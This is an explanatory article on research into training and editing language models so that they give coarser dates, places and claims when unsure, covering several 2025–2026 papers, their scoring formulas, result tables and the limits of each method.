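Ellinger and Groh asked when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. They prepared separate training answers for each model in four steps.

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Work out every coarser date that each reply implies. "14 March 1879" implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the 19th century.
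3. Find the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 replies share.
4. Rewrite the model's own replies so that they give this value, and train the model on them. If no value reaches 16, train it to reply "I don't know".

DRAG, the method from the GRANOLA QA paper, also uses what several replies have in common, but it has to generate those replies for every question, while a trained model generates only one.

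The film director David Lean died on 16 April 1991. Gemma 4, the largest of the four models, originally gave the date as 20 April. All 20 of its sampled replies put his death in April 1991, but fewer than 16 agreed on the day. After training it answered "April 1991", although Lean was not among the people in its training data. When the replies agreed on a day, the model could still give the full date after training. Ministral 3 gave Judy Garland's date of birth as 10 June 1922 in 19 of 20 replies, and still gave the full date after training.

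The method checks whether the replies agree, not whether they are true. The chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's replies put his birth in 1898. Training changed its answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which looks more careful but is still wrong.

Other kinds of question, such as who founded a company, made up 5% of the training by weight. Their answers came from GRANOLA QA, which orders them by level of detail. The target was the most detailed correct answer that the model rated above 20 wrong ones, provided the same was true of the correct answer at every coarser level.

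### What each part of a date is worth

Accuracy alone can't show whether such training helps, because a model that only ever named the century would usually be right. Ellinger and Groh therefore score a correct date by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

G = log(T / t) / log(T / d).

Here T is the span of possible dates before the answer, set at 1,000 years, t is the span that remains after it, and d is one day. An answer that gives the month leaves a span of a twelfth of a year, so it scores log(12,000) / log(365,000), or about 0.73. A false answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and giving no answer scores 0.

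| Answer | Score if correct | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. Oddly, a model needs more confidence to name a century than to name a day, because a wrong answer loses a full point in either case and a correct century earns much less than a correct day. If 16 matching replies out of 20 meant an 80% chance of being correct, a century that barely passed the training rule would lose points on average. A model that is certain of the month should add the day only if it is at least 87% sure of it.

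This score uses the width of the interval, which GRANOLA QA's exponential score does not, but it still depends on the choice of 1,000 years. If someone already knows that a meeting took place in 2023, the answer "2023" scores 0 and "July 2023" scores 0.42.

### Results for four models

The table shows the results for dates. The shares of false answers are calculated from the published scores with and without the penalty. The remaining questions got no answer.

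| Model | Correct, before → after training | False, before → after | Average score, before → after | Score at best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.30 |

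All four models gave fewer false dates after training. LFM's correct answers scored only 0.32 each on average, less than an answer that gives just the correct decade, which means many of them must have been very vague.

The last column is a control with no training. For each model, a program shortened every date in the original model's answers to the same level of precision. Ellinger and Groh chose this level afterwards to give the best score on the test questions: the century for LFM and the year for the others. Shortening Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, so on about 36 of every 100 questions it had given the right year but a wrong month or day.

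Ministral scored clearly better with training than with the fixed-level control, despite slightly lower accuracy, because the control also removes every correct day. Qwen also scored higher with training, but the difference could be due to chance. LFM scored about the same with either method, and Gemma scored clearly better with the control.

On questions about places, LFM and Qwen improved in both accuracy and score. Ministral's accuracy fell from 44% to 32%, but its score rose because its share of false answers dropped from 56% to 6%. It gave no answer to about 62% of these questions. Gemma's score fell from 0.19 to 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The plain instruction to answer more broadly when unsure raised Gemma's score to 0.33.

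Much of the benefit depends on the penalty for false answers. If a false answer scores 0 instead of −1, training slightly lowers Qwen's score for dates and lowers all four models' scores for places. Training is therefore worthwhile when a false date would do harm, but less so when the user can easily check a guess.

There is good evidence that the models learned to be less precise when unsure, rather than vaguer in general. Ellinger and Groh compared trained and untrained answers on three other sets of questions, including SimpleQA. All four models made their answers coarser more often where the original model had been less confident. The researchers also trained LFM on its own single answers, reworded in the same way, and it got slightly worse. This means the improvement came from what the 20 replies had in common, not from extra training.

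### Gemma's lost abstentions

Gemma did badly on questions unlike those in its training, which asked about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. After training, it answered 36% of the questions correctly, up from 25%, but it answered 61% falsely, up from 24%. It declined to answer 3%, down from about half.

Ellinger and Groh also compared the answers in pairs, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a false answer. An LLM judge compared the level of detail. The untrained Gemma ranked higher in 1,103 pairs, and in 916 of these it had abstained while the trained model gave a false answer.

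They suggest that the threshold of 16 replies may have encouraged Gemma to answer despite disagreement, but they did not retrain it with another threshold. Another possible explanation is that Gemma's training data had few examples of when to decline. Its replies about famous people usually agreed on something, so "I don't know" was the target for only 105 of its 4,339 questions about births and deaths, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma was then asked about much more obscure subjects. A developer who trains a model to give coarser answers should therefore check that it still declines when it can't give a useful answer.

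### Editing a long text claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of facts, and withholding all of it because one date is doubtful would lose the others. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose Selective Abstraction, which makes only the doubtful claims vaguer.

1. The model writes the full text.
2. It splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. A sentence about Amelia Earhart might yield separate claims about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth.
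3. It states its confidence in each claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and states its confidence in those.
5. A selection rule keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

Suppose the threshold is 85%, and the model is 60% confident that Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, 80% confident of July 1897 and 95% confident of 1897. The new text will give only the year.

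To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many people, or other things of the same type, each claim would fit. The information in a claim is

I = 1 − log(n) / log(N),

where N is the number of entries of that type in Wikidata and n is the number that fit the claim. Wikidata had 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has a value of 0.39. With 135,340 people born in England, "born in England" has a value of 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information. This is the same formula that Ellinger and Groh use for dates, with people in place of days.

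Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by that in the original. Risk is the share of claims that a fact-checking program could not support from Wikipedia. In an answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, a confidence threshold of 90 cut the risk from 26% to 14% and kept 83% of the information.

Goren and colleagues compared Selective Abstraction, their method of making doubtful claims vaguer, with deleting those claims. They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 other questions that need long answers. For each method they plotted risk against coverage and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions compared with deletion. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's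 biographies. Compared with a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once, the average reductions were about 7% and 8%, respectively.

The method relies on the model's stated confidence, so it leaves in false claims that the model is very confident about. Even heavy editing can leave errors. In an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, 55% of the claims initially lacked support. At a threshold of 95, the answer had lost half of its information, and 26% of its claims still lacked support. By then it included vague claims, such as that Oprah "participated in an event".

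Claims that each pass the threshold can also mislead when read together. The original version of the same answer listed $115 million raised by the campaign in eight weeks and another $2.8 million raised during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, only the $2.8 million remained, so a reader would take it for the total. Even so, Goren and colleagues found that human and LLM judges generally preferred edited texts to the originals.

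### Why the share of supported claims is not enough

Researchers often grade a long text by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Vague claims are easier to support, so this grade rewards a model for giving less information. A biography with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. Correcting the two false claims would raise the score to 100%, but so would deleting them or replacing all ten claims with "she was a person". Measuring coverage reveals the problem with the last of these texts, because "she was a person" is true of everyone in the list and so gives no information.

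The results in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show the same effect. The paper's program keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version or leaves it out, depending on how well the evidence supports each version. For example, if the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't support the year, the program keeps Geneva and removes the year.

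A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its vaguer form. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. The table shows the results for 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to 2,280 prompts. The third column is calculated from the number of claims kept and the amount of detail retained.

| Method | Supported share of claims kept | Claims made vaguer | Average score |
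|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the text unchanged | 92.3% | 0 | 0.846 |
| Delete weak claims | 98.8% | 0 | 0.902 |
| Allow vaguer versions, fixed thresholds | 99.3% | about 2,100 | 0.852 |
| Allow vaguer versions, tuned thresholds | 98.6% | about 260 | 0.913 |

The program with fixed thresholds achieved the highest share of supported claims by making about 2,100 claims vaguer, but its average score was hardly better than the unedited text's. Huang and colleagues then tuned the thresholds on separate prompts to get the best score while keeping unsupported claims below 10%. The tuned program made only about 2% of the claims vaguer and had the best score.

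It scored only 0.011 higher than deletion, partly because 92% of the original claims already had support, so there was little to repair. The score is also crude, because every vaguer version earns 0.6, whether it omits only the day from a date or keeps only the century.

The pairwise comparison that Ellinger and Groh used for Gemma has a similar weakness. If both answers are correct, the more detailed one wins, but any correct answer, however vague, beats a false one or an abstention. They tested this weakness with stock replies such as "was written by an author", which won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Against the trained Qwen, the stock replies won 48% of comparisons and lost 33%.

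### Confidence that does not carry over

Anyone who is sure that a meeting took place on 21 July 2023 should be at least as sure that it took place in July 2023. Language models are not always this consistent. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) used their TimeStress dataset to test 18 models, now about two years old or older, on 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period.

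One such fact is that Barack Obama was president of the United States. The researchers checked whether a model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as the answer for 2011 than for 1998. They repeated the comparison with other years, with months such as November 1998, and with full dates. They counted a model as knowing a fact at a given level of detail only if it gave the answer a higher probability for every correct time than for any incorrect one.

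The five most consistent models failed the test at one level of granularity on an average of 38% of the facts for which they passed it at another. With questions in chat format, the average was 32%. The most consistent model, Gemma 2 27B, passed the month-level test on 70% of the facts for which it passed the year-level test.

The test is strict because one error in dozens of comparisons counts as failure. Gemma 2 passed at all three levels for only 6% of the facts. Some failures are probably near misses rather than gaps in knowledge. The questions also ask who held a position at a given time, which is different from recalling a date.

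Still, this inconsistency could affect Selective Abstraction, in which the model rates vaguer versions of its own claims. It might reject "July 2023" even though it would accept "21 July 2023". Goren and colleagues give the model the original claim's confidence score when they ask it to rate the vaguer versions, which may help. Ellinger and Groh avoid the problem in their training dates by using a program to derive the month from the full date. For places, they assume that a model that names a city can also name its country, which they list as a limitation.

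### Sources that lack the requested detail

A model that answers from a document has a different problem when the document lacks the requested detail. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) alters questions that models could answer, or their source texts, so that the models should refuse. One of its six types of defect is a granularity mismatch. For example, the question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, but the text gives only two salaries.

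The model has to reply with a code that names the defect. On questions with a single source passage, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result for granularity mismatches, 31.1%, while models identified missing information in 76% to 98% of cases. The low granularity score understates how careful the models were, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. On mismatches of medium severity, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right code 25% of the time and the code for missing information about half the time.

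These results provide little evidence about coarse dates. Most of the published examples involve the wrong scale, such as working out a national speed limit from the limits in two cities, or the world's average carbon dioxide level from a reading on one street. If a source gives "July 2023" and the question asks for the day, it isn't obvious which code applies, because the text has relevant information at too coarse a level but the day is missing.

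In one kind of test item, the researchers delete the month from a date in the source and ask only for the year. The model should then answer normally. This fits the idea of required precision, since the question doesn't require the month.

But the prompt doesn't allow partial answers. The model must answer completely or, if it can't, return only a code. A model that replied "July 2023" to a question about the day would be marked as failing to refuse. Most people would find "July 2023, but the minutes don't give the day" more useful than a code.

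### Unknown detail and dropped detail

These methods improve an answer when the model doesn't have the missing detail, but not when it had the detail and left it out. Developers can often find out which case they have. If the model was given a source document, they can check whether it contains the day. If the model answered from memory, they can ask the question 20 times and see whether the replies agree. Ministral gave the same birthday for Judy Garland in 19 of 20 replies, so an answer of "1922" would have left out a detail that the model could recall. Gemma's replies about David Lean did not agree on a day, so its answer of "April 1991" did not leave out a day that it could reliably recall. Matching replies can still be wrong, as with the 20 about Harold Urey's birth.

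These methods can also make answers coarser than the question asked for. An underconfident model will make correct claims vaguer, and a score based only on errors won't reflect the loss. Cutting all of Ministral's dates to the year likewise removes the day even when it was correct. That control can be used to measure how often a model adds false detail, but not how often it leaves out true detail, because it only shortens answers.

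Ellinger and Groh argue that a coarse answer at least shows which part is uncertain, whereas "probably March 10, 1879" could mean doubt about the day, the month or the year. This advantage depends on readers trusting that the model gives all the detail it can, which they have no way to test. Once a few answers have left out days the model could have given, readers can no longer take a missing day as a sign of uncertainty.

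When a model's answer is less precise than the user asked for, the model should give the reason, because it affects what the user does next. If a meeting's minutes don't include the day, the user needs another document. If two documents give different days, the user can compare them. If the model is answering from memory, a web search may find the missing detail.

Ellinger and Groh trained their models to give only the shorter date, without such an explanation, but they suggest combining coarser answers with statements of uncertainty in future work. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers in high-stakes settings when a model has made claims vaguer. In a long text, a note on every altered claim would be hard to read. Huang and colleagues suggest that other software could use the record of what their program kept, changed and removed, for example to audit the text or search for more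 evidence.

A model's explanation for a coarser answer also has to be true. If the model says that the meeting minutes don't give the day when they do, the asker may stop looking, which is worse than if the model had given no explanation. A program can check this claim against the minutes. When the model answers from memory, there is no document to check, so it should say only that it is unsure of the day, not that the day is unknown.
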